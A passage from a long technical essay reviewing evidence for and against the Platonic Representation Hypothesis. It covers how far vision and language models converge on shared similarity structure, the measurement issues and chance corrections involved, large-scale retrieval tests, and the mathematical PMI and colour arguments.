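Language models that agreed more with DINOv2 also did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Huh and colleagues took this as evidence that agreement reflects a more accurate picture of reality. But the better language models also tended to be larger, so the experiment could not separate the effect of capability from any effect of size on the measurement.

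### Three pressures towards one representation

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The first is that models have to solve many tasks at once. A model that only has to tell animals from vehicles can place dogs and wolves almost anywhere among the animals. If it also has to predict which animals bark and which live in houses, fewer arrangements will work. Predicting the next word is a broad task, since the next word may depend on grammar, geography or the habits of dogs. Filling in missing patches of photographs also requires many different predictions. As tasks and data grow, fewer representations should be able to handle all of them.

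The second reason is capacity. If a task has a best representation, two small networks may both be unable to form it and learn different ones instead. Larger networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to come close to the best representation and therefore to each other. This argument assumes that the best representations for predicting text and predicting images are similar, which is much of what the hypothesis is meant to establish.

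The third is simplicity. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend towards simple solutions even when training doesn't explicitly reward it, and that this tendency grows with size. Without this tendency, greater capacity might make networks more varied, because a very large network could solve the same tasks in many complicated ways.

If the claim is about similarity structure, it depends heavily on the third pressure, the preference for simplicity. Tasks determine what information a representation must contain, but not how far apart it must place things. If one model stretches the direction that separates dogs from wolves, its later layers can undo the stretch and give the same answers. A preference for simplicity might rule out such variants, but the simplest arrangement for a network that processes pixels need not be the simplest for one that processes words. The Wikipedia results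 cannot show which pressure is responsible, because larger models usually have more capacity, more data and more tasks. Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for an idealised world and a study of colour.

### What a caption leaves out

A sentence and a picture rarely contain the same information. On their project page, Huh and colleagues point out that the word "apple" does not specify whether the fruit is red or green. They also doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. An anonymous reviewer gave them an example of the reverse, the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture conveys. Two models cannot arrive at the same representation if their training data differ in this way.

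They therefore suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the information shared by the two inputs limits how closely the models can agree. To test this, they took pictures with very detailed descriptions and had a language model summarise each description at several lengths. Agreement with vision models rose as the captions got longer. This fits the weaker hypothesis, and suggests that a low score may partly reflect captions that lack detail.

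The computer vision researcher Alexei Efros told Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas most of what people encounter is harder to translate. He said there is a reason to visit an art museum instead of just reading the catalogue. If he is right, the experiment tests the hypothesis where it is most likely to succeed. Christopher Wolfram, who studies language models at the University of Chicago, pointed out more generally that one dataset does not show how the result would carry over to others.

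Huh and colleagues concede other limits to the hypothesis. They had not seen the same convergence in robotics, which has no standard way of representing the world comparable to those for text and images. Systems with a single narrow purpose may use shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Researchers also often try to build systems that reason as people do, so models may be converging partly on what their designers prefer. This explanation is hard to separate from the hypothesis, since vision and language models now commonly use the same few designs and training methods.

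### How much agreement is 0.16?

A score of 0.16 means that the two models share an average of 1.6 of each picture's ten neighbours. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours, so the agreement is about 16 times chance, or slightly less after allowing for the search over layers. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

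Different situations could produce this score. The 1,024 pictures might fall into 16 groups of 64, such as animals, buildings and portraits. If both models separate the groups perfectly but arrange the pictures inside each group at random, a picture's ten neighbours come from the 63 others in its group, and the expected score is 10/63, or 0.159. Both models would place a dog among the animals, but its neighbours within that group would match only by chance. Alternatively, the models could share all ten neighbours for 15% of the pictures and match only by chance on the rest, which gives 0.158. The average alone does not distinguish these two cases or show whether dogs are among the pictures whose neighbours match.

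The number of pictures also matters. A varied collection of 1,024 may include only a few dogs, so even a picture's ten nearest neighbours can show rather different things. Koepke and colleagues later repeated the comparison on a far larger scale.

### What remains after a correction for chance

Gröger and colleagues reran the Wikipedia comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models to see how much of the trend comes from model size. Longer embeddings raise CKA, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to pick the best score from.

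The first effect arises because embeddings with many numbers are almost at right angles to each other unless something systematic brings them together. In each model, an item then resembles little except itself, so the two similarity tables look alike however the models arrange the items. Gröger and colleagues prove that this also happens when two models do share some structure. In one of their constructions, the true CKA can be 0.25, but the CKA measured on a fixed number of items approaches 1 as the embeddings grow longer. In the Wikipedia comparison, the longest embeddings had eight times as many numbers as there were pictures.

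Their shuffling correction yields a threshold τ, which only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s above τ then becomes

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

In an invented example, a small language model has a CKA of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.40, while a large one has a CKA of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.60. The raw score rises with size, but both calibrated scores are 0.25. Calibration changes the nearest-neighbour score much less, because its chance level does not depend on the length of the embeddings. A score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 would become 0.14.

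Gröger and colleagues then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' capability. The table gives these correlations before and after calibration. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line trend.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for chance similarity | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (DINOv2 only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
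| Shared neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in shared neighbours remains almost unchanged, but the trend in the measures over the whole set weakens or vanishes, which removes most of the evidence that more capable models agree more on the overall arrangement. All 204 model pairs still agree more than chance would explain, both by CKA and by shared neighbours.

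Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. Under this hypothesis, networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not necessarily on all the distances between items. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agreed on every distance would also agree on every neighbourhood. They found the same pattern with short videos in place of pictures, although only the larger video models showed the rise in shared neighbours.

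Gröger and colleagues also conclude that models do not agree on how close neighbours are, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a version of CKA that counts only items very close together, and its calibrated scores fell to about zero. If hardly any items are that close, both models' similarity tables contain little more than each item's similarity to itself, leaving almost nothing to compare. The raw scores suggest that this happened, since they were near 1 for almost any embeddings. When the researchers widened the range somewhat, significant agreement reappeared.

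The loss of the global trend is also in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that it can result from calibrating the best score over all layers. The best shuffled scores may come from layers where chance scores are unusually high, which makes the threshold too strict for other layers where the real agreement may lie. In the first generation of LLaMA models, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. Taken at face value, this would mean that larger models agree markedly less with vision. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, either halfway through the language model or at its end, calibration did not reverse the trend. They conclude that whether models converge on the whole arrangement is still an open question.

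Shi and colleagues also point out that models agree on all distances in the idealised argument behind the Platonic hypothesis, but the Wikipedia experiment measured only shared neighbours. Stretching all of a model's long distances without changing the order of its distances could change its similarity structure while keeping every neighbourhood the same. So even if the rise in shared neighbours survives the correction for chance, it only partly supports the Platonic hypothesis.

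### Where agreement arises, and what counts as high

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of vision-only and language-only models with untrained networks, joint models and pairs of models of the same kind. They used newer models than Huh and colleagues had, but kept the same 1,024 pictures and the same number of neighbours, ten.

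They also report the agreement between every pair of layers, not only the best pair. On the Wikipedia pictures, the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B agree mainly in their later layers, with a peak of 0.143. This suggests the agreement depends on information the models compute from their inputs, such as what a picture shows, rather than on simple features like edges or individual words. The last layers are never the best match, perhaps because they specialise in each model's own task.

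The agreement also occupies a small part of each model's space. Herbst and colleagues reduced the embeddings to the directions along which they vary most. About 100 directions captured most of the agreement, although the language models' embeddings have between 1,536 and 5,120 numbers. Keeping only enough directions to cover 40% of the variation left most scores unchanged or slightly higher. Much of what each model represents is therefore irrelevant to its agreement with the other, and some of it slightly lowers that agreement. The agreement collapsed when the researchers kept only a few directions, so it depends on more than one or two broad contrasts, such as indoors versus outdoors.

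Two vision models agree with each other much more closely than a vision model and a language model do, with a peak score of 0.538 on the same Wikipedia pictures. Two language models reach about 0.5. The cross-modal score of 0.143 is 14 times chance, but only a little over a quarter of what good models of the same kind achieve.

Wikipedia is an unfavourable test in one respect, because Herbst and colleagues describe its captions as short and noisy. They also used COCO, which has concise captions that people wrote to describe the pictures, and DOCCI, which has long and detailed ones. On these datasets, the best pairs of vision-only and language-only models scored above 0.3. The language models in those pairs had further training to place texts of similar meaning close together, so the improvement over Wikipedia may not come from the captions alone. For the joint models, the table compares each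 model's embeddings of the pictures with its embeddings of the captions.

| Models compared | Wikipedia | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only with language-only | 0.143 (DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B) | above 0.3 | above 0.3 |
| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |

On COCO and DOCCI, the best pairs of separately trained models do better than CLIP and SigLIP 2, two joint models that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP and SigLIP 2 can process only short texts, so the researchers split long captions into pieces and averaged the results, but the ranking stayed the same when they shortened the captions. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer joint model, does better than all of them.

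CLIP and SigLIP 2 can connect pictures with words despite their low neighbour scores. Their training brings each picture close to its own caption and keeps it away from other captions. This can succeed even if a picture of a dog has different neighbours among the pictures than its caption has among the captions. For the same reason, two separately trained models with a higher neighbour score are not necessarily better than CLIP at finding the right caption for a picture.

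Better captions also affect the trend on which the Platonic hypothesis depends. Koepke and colleagues had found that the trend no longer held for newer language models on the Wikipedia pictures. Herbst and colleagues compared 21 language models' agreement with DINOv3 to their scores on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. The correlation was 0.46 on Wikipedia but 0.66 on DOCCI. It was still 0.59 after they cut the DOCCI captions to about a tenth of their length, so detail alone does not explain the difference. They suggest that the captions need to be clean and describe what is visible.

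The trend also depends on which test is used to measure capability. On DOCCI, language models' agreement with vision models had a correlation of 0.73 with their scores on a test of school science questions, but no significant correlation with their scores on GSM8K, the mathematics problems that Huh and colleagues had used to support their hypothesis. Agreement with vision models seems to go with knowing facts about dogs and other things in the world, but not with skill in arithmetic. This makes the hypothesis narrower than a claim about capable models in general. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) likewise describes the agreement between language and vision models as partial and mostly a result of scale.

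Even with good captions, the gap between vision and language models is hard to interpret. Two vision models receive the same picture, but a language model receives only what someone wrote about it. One DOCCI caption mentions a black teddy bear's tan paws, its tattered red bow and the shadow on the wall behind it. The shortest version leaves out the paws and the state of the bow. Part of the gap between 0.3 and the ceiling of 0.5 must come from such omissions rather than from different ways of representing the same information. Comparing two language models that read different people's descriptions of the same pictures would give a fairer ceiling, because their inputs would also differ in what they leave out.

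## The same comparison with millions of pictures

The 1,024 Wikipedia pictures used for many of these results show subjects as varied as maps, ferries and sea snails, so few of them closely resemble any given picture. Koepke and colleagues argue that this makes vision and language models appear to agree more than they do. For example, one picture shows a lighthouse on the island of Schiermonnikoog. The captions that a language model places nearest to its caption include those for a Welsh beach, a mountain, a street in Vienna and a brewpub. If a vision model also places the beach near the lighthouse, the two models agree partly because the set contains no closer match.

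With a million captions to search, the same language model finds captions about the beach on Schiermonnikoog and several other lighthouses. The average cosine similarity between an item and its nearest neighbour rises from 0.50 to 0.76 for captions and from 0.80 to 0.91 for pictures. With closer matches available, the two models' nearest neighbours are less likely to overlap, because items can be similar in more than one way.

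Suppose the small set contains a photograph of a spaniel leaping for a ball and only one other dog, a sleeping greyhound. Both models would probably choose the greyhound as most similar to the spaniel, which counts as a match. Among a million pictures, the vision model might find a terrier leaping in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about another spaniel. Both choices are closer to the original than the greyhound was, but they no longer agree. Something similar happened with a real picture of the back of a Volvo S80. In the small set, the language model's nearest caption described a Holden station wagon. Among a million pictures, its nearest caption described the front of an S80, and the vision model chose a different picture.

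### From a thousand candidates to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures as test items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections of captioned pictures, with up to a million from Wikipedia or up to 15 million from the web dataset LAION-400M. They used the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. Before searching, they removed duplicate pictures and captions, since a copy is an easy match for both models.

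With k = 10, the mutual nearest-neighbour score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 candidates to 0.008 among 15 million. With k = 1, where a match requires both models to have the same nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same modality, to check whether agreement between any two models falls this sharply as the collection grows. OpenLLaMA-3B and the larger OpenLLaMA-13B chose the same nearest caption between 59% and 62% of the time at every collection size up to a million. Two sizes of DINOv2 chose the same nearest picture between 35% and 45% of the time. These comparisons are lenient because the models in each pair share a family and a training recipe. But the score for DINOv2 and CLIP's vision model, which have different recipes, was also much steadier than the cross-modal score. Over this range, no same-modality score fell by more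 than half, while the cross-modal score for k = 1 fell about fiftyfold.

Several other explanations for the fall also failed. The researchers had chosen the best pair of layers on the small set, but choosing again at each size made no real difference. Replacing either model with a larger one or one from another family didn't prevent the fall. New captions of almost 500 words each, written by Google's Gemini, raised the scores but didn't prevent the fall either. The score also fell when the researchers paired a language model with video or sound models, with up to 100,000 items to search.

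### Tiny, but 12,000 times chance

A score of 0.008 is close to zero, but two unrelated models would score far lower on average. As the collection grows, their average score shrinks even faster than the measured one.

| | 1,024 candidates | 15 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Score, k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Expected by chance | 0.0098 | 0.0000007 |
| Multiple of chance | 14 | 12,000 |

(Among one million candidates, 0.008 would be 800 times chance.)

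A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can argue that the models agree on much finer distinctions than the small set could reveal. Agreement on about 14 broad groups of equal size, with a random order inside each, would be enough to explain the score on the small set. With 15 million candidates, each of those groups would contain over a million items, and the expected score would be about 0.00001. The actual score is hundreds of times higher and would require perfect agreement on about 12,000 groups. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) describes the large-scale result as much weaker than the agreement between language models but still above the random baseline.

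Critics can reply that the score is still far below the same-modality ceiling and rests on very few matches. With k = 10, a score of 0.008 means about 80 shared neighbours across all 1,024 test pictures. With k = 1, a score of 0.001 means about one. Koepke and colleagues report that most of the matches they found at this scale were near-copies that their filter had missed, such as the same photograph cropped a few pixels differently. Two models can both recognise near-copies while agreeing very little about how different things are related. If near-copies account for many of the 80 shared neighbours, the multiple of 12,000 is weak evidence of shared concepts. A count that excludes them would show how much fine agreement remains.

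The score hardly changes if k grows with the collection. With k = n/100, an item's neighbours in each model are the closest 1% of the collection, or 10 among 1,024 pictures and 10,000 among a million. If about one picture in a hundred showed a dog, the neighbours of a dog picture could be all the other dog pictures, in any order. Herbst and colleagues found that the score was similarly stable when they reduced the DOCCI set from 1,024 pictures to 102 and k from 10 to 1.

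Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original experiment measured only coarse structure, because 10 out of 1,024 is also about 1%. They make the same point about Gröger and colleagues' evidence for shared neighbourhoods, which used neighbourhoods of about this relative size. Even the coarse agreement is limited, since a stable score near 0.135 means that the models share only about an eighth of the items each places in the closest 1%.

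### Newer language models and the rising trend

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that agreement rises as models improve. Among a million Wikipedia pictures, the advantage of stronger language models disappeared at k = 10 but returned at k = 10,000. The stronger models therefore matched DINOv2 better on broad neighbourhoods but not on the closest neighbours.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend on the original 1,024 pictures extends to newer models. They fitted a straight line to the 19 older language models, predicting each model's agreement with DINOv2 from its score on a test of ability, and then used the line to predict the agreement of 36 newer models. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the group's average, and negative for predictions worse than the average.

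| Test of ability | R², older models | R², recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting Wikipedia text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logical reasoning) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continues on Wikitext and HellaSwag, which are close to what language models learn to do in training. On the other four tests, newer models score higher without agreeing more with DINOv2, possibly because developers now train many models further to follow instructions or solve problems, which might pull their representations away from vision. But recent models without this extra training also didn't follow the trend. When the researchers used RSA or CKA to measure agreement, they obtained negative values on all six tests,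 although the older models had shown only a weak trend under CKA.

A negative R² shows that the old line predicts the new models poorly, but ability and agreement may still be related. The trend may have levelled off, or it may continue at a lower slope. Every comparison also used a version of DINOv2 as the vision model, and keeping that model fixed may limit how far agreement can rise. The Wikipedia captions may limit it too, since Herbst and colleagues found a stronger trend with cleaner captions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports that agreement generally rises with the capacity of the language model. This held for shared neighbours and for a measure over the whole set, which connects all the items in each model by the shortest network of links and compares how much the networks overlap. The simplest form of the prediction, that any gain in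 ability brings language closer to vision, has therefore failed, but a narrower version may survive.

### Dogs among other dogs

ImageNet is better suited to separating coarse from fine structure because its pictures are sorted into categories. In the first version of their study, Koepke and colleagues took one test picture from each of 1,000 categories and looked for its nearest neighbour in each model among 49 others from every category. The language model, OpenLLaMA, used descriptions of nearly 1,000 words. The nearest neighbour came from the right category 46% of the time for DINOv2 and 58% of the time for OpenLLaMA, but it was the same item for both models in only about 11% of cases. They took this as evidence that both models form sensible categories but arrange the items within them differently.

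But 11% is more agreement than shared categories alone would produce. Two models that always chose the same category and then picked at random within it would pick the same item about 2% of the time (once in 49). Unless near-copies explain the difference, the models also agree to some extent about which pictures within a category are most alike.

The revised study replaces this test with measures computed over whole sets. It compares DINOv2 with 12 language models given Gemini's descriptions of the pictures, and reports the results as shares of a ceiling that comes from comparing vision models with each other.

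| What is compared | Share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| All pictures, by CKA | 83–92% |
| All pictures, by RSA | 51–58% |
| Averages of whole categories, by RSA | about 84% |
| Pictures within one category, by RSA | 77–85% |

CKA shows much more agreement between the models than RSA does because the largest directions of variation dominate the CKA score. The researchers tested the effect of these directions by keeping only the largest few in each model and recalculating RSA. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, agreement peaked at 0.75 with just three directions and fell to 0.55 as they restored the rest. Those three directions contain about 30% of the variation in each model but account for 80% of the weight in CKA.

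The smaller directions could be noise, which would lower agreement without showing any difference in organisation. But restoring them lowered the agreement between two vision models by only 0.02, so they must contain something that both vision models share and the language model lacks. Koepke and colleagues reply that each model's reduced version matches its full version better as they add directions. This is weaker evidence because it would happen with noise too, since the reduced version eventually becomes the full one.

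*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* describes a similar concentration in an image model and a text model trained separately. After the rotation that best aligned them, their embeddings had a correlation of 0.70 along the main direction and about 0.1 along the sixtieth. This is consistent with Herbst and colleagues needing roughly 100 directions to preserve shared neighbours, since three directions may be enough to tell which items are far apart but not to find the ten closest.

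The last row of the table shows that the models come closer to the ceiling when they order pictures within a category than when they order the whole set. This fits less well with Koepke and colleagues' summary that the gap between vision and language is largest where the structure is finest. If "fine" means the order of items within a category, the summary doesn't match the figures.

The score for the whole set is probably low because nearly all the pairs RSA compares come from different categories. The reported scores use 15 pictures from each of 1,000 categories, which gives more than 112 million pairs, and fewer than one in a thousand of these are from the same category. The score therefore mostly reflects comparisons across categories, such as whether a particular spaniel is closer to a particular teapot or to a particular bus, and has almost nothing to do with how the models arrange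 spaniels relative to one another. Many of the distances across categories are nearly equal, so directions with little variation determine their order. Averaging the pictures in each category removes their individual peculiarities, and the score rises to about 84% of the ceiling.

The summary is correct if "fine" means small differences in distance anywhere in the set, but it does not show that the models fail to agree about the contents of a category. The within-category figure has limits as well. A few broad contrasts, such as close-ups against distant shots, could produce much of the agreement, just as jellyfish and cars raise an RSA score for dogs. The figure is also a share of a ceiling, which may be lower within a category because two vision models may agree less there than over the whole set. The models could produce this figure even if the nearest spaniel to a given picture were rarely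 the same in both.

### How much a longer description helps

Koepke and colleagues tested how much missing detail in the captions matters by having Gemini describe each ImageNet picture at lengths from one sentence to more than 1,000 words. Agreement rose with length until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then stopped rising, well below the ceiling. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pages, better captions raised RSA from 0.48 to 0.64, while pairs of language models reached 0.92 to 0.99 on the same text.

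Koepke and colleagues infer that the gap remains because the two kinds of model organise the same information differently. The early halt is good evidence that more words of the same sort will not close the gap. It is weaker evidence that no relevant information is missing, because even 1,000 words cannot specify a dog's exact pose or the pattern of its coat. The researchers also average a language model's numbers over the whole description, so each new detail has less influence on the result. The high ceiling set by pairs of language models is also a demanding standard, because both models in each pair read identical text.

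### When one picture has many captions

All these tests pair each picture with one text. In practice, a photograph of a dog on a beach can be described in many ways, and "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs. Koepke and colleagues tested how this affects the score with CycleReward, a dataset that provides 12 generated pictures for each caption and 11 generated captions for each real photograph. Using all 12 pictures per caption instead of one lowered the score for k = 10 from 0.119 to 0.012. Adding captions to each photograph lowered it from 0.110 to 0.008.

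The nearest-neighbour score falls because several pictures can share one caption. Once there are 12 pictures of a dog on a beach, the nearest neighbours of each one are mostly the other 11. The caption appears only once on the text side, so its nearest neighbour has to be a different caption, perhaps about a dog in a park. The two models' neighbours then differ even if neither model's representation of dogs has changed. RSA and CKA scores stayed almost level as the researchers added pictures or captions, which confirms this. In the revised version of the study, the researchers therefore treat the fall as a limitation of the nearest-neighbour score and not as evidence against shared structure.

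*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) draws a more positive conclusion from data of this kind. It measures agreement between two models by fitting a linear map from one model's embeddings to the other's on four fifths of 1,000 items, then testing how well the map predicts the embeddings of the rest. One experiment used pairs of generated pictures from which people had chosen the one that better suited the text. For every pair of models, the map worked better on the set of preferred pictures than on the set of rejected ones. The paper concludes that the models share fine distinctions that matter to people.

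The experiment supports a more modest conclusion. If the rejected pictures more often leave out something the text mentions, even a map that captures only coarse structure would fit them less well. The experiment also compares averages over two sets, so it doesn't show that the models would choose the preferred picture in any particular pair.

He and colleagues give better evidence that the agreement depends on content. In their main experiments, turning photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees had little effect on agreement, but removing either the objects in a scene or the background around them lowered it considerably. Scrambling the words of a caption made it much harder to predict the text embedding from the picture. A scrambled caption still names the same objects, so the language model's embedding must also depend on how the words fit together.

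He and colleagues also found that agreement rose as they averaged more captions of the same picture, up to about ten, or more pictures for the same caption, up to about seven. Averaging unrelated captions or pictures did not help. They suggest that averaging removes what is peculiar to each example and leaves a core of meaning that does not depend on words or images.

This fits the ImageNet results, where category averages agreed much better than individual pictures did. It may also help explain why the dictionary experiments, which average many photographs and many sentences, could match thousands of categories to words. A vision model and a language model are therefore more likely to agree about dogs in general than about any particular dog. Averaging removes many details, so it can't show whether the models share them. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test shared neighbours,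 so their findings do not contradict the fall in the nearest-neighbour score.

### Separate worlds or universals

Koepke and colleagues interpret their findings using an idea from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that every organism lives in its own perceptual world, or Umwelt, which depends on its senses. A tick's world consists largely of differences in temperature, and a bat's of echoes. Koepke and colleagues suggest that a model's training data give it an Umwelt too, so a language model and a vision model might represent the world equally well without ever converging on the same representation. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that they expected future evidence to favour von Uexküll over Plato.

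*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) develops the idea independently and applies it to brains as well as artificial networks. It proposes that a system's representations are a compromise among the constraints under which it develops. For a network, these include its design, training data and objective. If so, differences between systems are more than noise around a common ideal and need to be explained.

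The experiments fit the Umwelt view, but they don't rule out a weaker Platonic one. Both views allow for some overlap, and they differ mainly in what should happen as models improve. If the Umwelt view is right, better vision and language models should eventually stop becoming more alike, because pixels and words will always favour different arrangements. The levelling-off among newer language models supports this, although the researchers improved only the language side of the comparison.

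Phillip Isola, the senior author of the Platonic hypothesis, and Alexei Efros, one of Koepke's co-authors, had already disagreed in Quanta Magazine about what such evidence is worth. Efros, who has advised three of the hypothesis's four authors, thinks the differences between models reveal more than the similarities. Isola finds convergence more compelling than its absence. "The endeavor of science is to find the universals," he said, and argued that cataloguing disagreements explains less.

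Isola has a point, because two models can differ for uninteresting reasons, such as bad captions or an unsuitable measure, whereas agreement far above chance needs an explanation. But the Platonic hypothesis also predicts that agreement will grow, and no result could count against that prediction if researchers may set aside every set of pictures on which the models diverge. To make it testable, the hypothesis's defenders would need to say in advance which features of the world all good models should represent alike, and under what conditions.

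## Two proofs that different data can lead to one representation

Two mathematical arguments each describe a simplified world in which models trained on different kinds of data must arrive at the same representation. Huh and colleagues gave the first when they proposed the Platonic hypothesis in 2024. Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun published the second in October 2026, in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*.

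### A world of separate events

Huh and colleagues imagine a world that is a sequence of separate events, such as the appearance of a dog or a leash. A model has access only to observations of these events, such as photographs or words. The main assumption is that observation is one-to-one, meaning that every event has exactly one photograph and one word, and no two events share either.

The model learns from pairs of observations. Some pairs come from nearby moments in the sequence, and the others combine two moments picked independently. The model has to tell the two kinds of pair apart, which is called contrastive learning. It gives each observation an embedding and uses the dot product of two embeddings to estimate the log odds that the observations come from nearby moments.

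The result depends on a quantity called pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b, and P(a) and P(b) are the overall frequencies of a and b. PMI is 0 if a and b occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

Suppose a share q of the training pairs are nearby ones. The pair (a, b) then turns up as a nearby pair with probability q · P(a, b), and as an independent pair with probability (1 − q) · P(a) · P(b). The odds are the first number divided by the second, so

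log odds = PMI(a, b) + log [q / (1 − q)]

The last term is the same for every pair, so a model that estimates the odds perfectly has dot products equal to PMI plus a constant.

For example, take a world with only three kinds of event. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 nearby pairs.

| | Dog | Leash | Jellyfish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Leash | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
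| Jellyfish | 20 | 20 | 760 | 800 |

Dogs occur 20 times next to leashes and 20 times next to jellyfish. But jellyfish make up 80% of this world, so chance would produce 80 pairs of dog and jellyfish and 10 of dog and leash. With logarithms to base 2, the PMI of dog and leash is log(20/10) = 1, and that of dog and jellyfish is log(20/80) = −2. If four out of five training pairs are nearby ones, the constant is log 4 = 2, and the dot products are 3 and 0. The arrows for "dog" and "jellyfish" are therefore at right angles, while those for "dog" and "leash" are about 49 degrees apart.

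Because every event has one word and one photograph, the table for photographs contains the same counts. A vision model trained this way therefore learns the same PMI values as the language model. A different share of nearby pairs would shift all its dot products by the same amount, which leaves the distances between embeddings unchanged. The two models therefore have identical similarity structures.

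This also requires that embeddings with the necessary dot products exist. If dogs and leashes occurred next to each other more often than next to their own kind, the arrows for "dog" and "leash" would have to match each other better than either matches itself, which is impossible. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable embeddings exist if no two different events occur together more often than chance and their PMI values are close enough together. Dog and leash break this condition, yet suitable embeddings still exist for the counts above. They call the condition "somewhat strict" and expect that it can be relaxed. As it stands, their proof does not cover worlds in which different things tend to occur together, and those tendencies are much of what a useful model has to learn.

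### Where captions break the argument

Real captions are not one-to-one with pictures. Suppose half the dogs in the example are outdoors and half indoors, and that 18 of the 20 pairs of dog and leash involve a dog outdoors. The two kinds of dog look different in photographs, where the PMI with "leash" is about 1.8 for outdoor dogs and −1.3 for indoor dogs. If the captions call both kinds "dog", the language model has only a single value of 1. A rotation cannot map that one point to two different points on the vision side.

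Many captions can also fit one photograph. If some writers put "dog" and others "puppy" or "Rex", the language model has several words for one event, and each occurs in a different context. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't hold when observation loses information or involves chance, as it does in almost all photography and writing.

Even with one-to-one observations, the proof requires photographs and text to record events equally often. People rarely write that a dog has four legs, but most photographs of dogs show legs, so the two tables of counts would differ.

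The proof also applies only to contrastive learning. Some real models learn this way, including SimCLR for images and SimCSE for sentences, but the language models in the Wikipedia experiment predict the next word. Huh and colleagues cite other work suggesting that predictive models also learn which things occur together, but that work does not prove that the models' similarities equal PMI.

### Colours in text, in pixels and to the eye

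Huh and colleagues checked their argument on colour, where they could compare text and images with human perception. They built on *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021). Abdou's team used a survey in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples. They kept the 18 most common names and gave each one the average position, in a colour space called CIELAB, of the samples that people called by it. CIELAB has one dimension for lightness, one from red to green and one from blue to yellow, and distances in it correspond to how different two colours look to people.

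Abdou and colleagues represented the text side with embeddings of the colour names from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, averaged over many sentences. They then calculated RSA with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs of distances that the two spaces rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The best layers of BERT and ELECTRA scored between 0.23 and 0.26. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.25 means that the text and perceptual spaces rank 62.5% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement is modest but real, since shuffling the colours removed it.

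Much simpler methods came close. FastText, which gives each word a single fixed embedding, scored 0.23. Describing each colour name by its PMI with every other word in the vocabulary scored up to 0.17. Counts of which words occur together therefore account for a good part of the agreement, as expected from the PMI argument.

The agreement was also mostly coarse. Both CIELAB and BERT place violet near purple, lavender, pink and orange, and far from aqua, olive, black and grey. Abdou and colleagues found no consistent agreement on the order of colours within such groups.

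They obtained more impressive figures by fitting a linear map from text embeddings to CIELAB. For BERT and ELECTRA, the map explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation in colour than it did after the colours were shuffled. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the text embedding of each colour sample was an average over the names people gave it. A sample that most people called "green" and a few called "turquoise" would lie between the embeddings of the two words, but closer to that of "green". Even arbitrary embeddings for the 18 names would preserve these proportions, and a linear map could probably recover much of the colour from the proportions.

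Huh and colleagues avoided the linear map because it distorts distances and can easily overfit only 20 colours. They took the colours' names from the same survey and measured the distances between their embeddings in two language models, one contrastive and one predictive. For images, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart and calculated the PMI of each pair of colours. They turned each set of values into a three-dimensional layout, then rotated, scaled and, if necessary, mirrored it to fit CIELAB. They judged the plotted layouts roughly the same for text, images and human perception.

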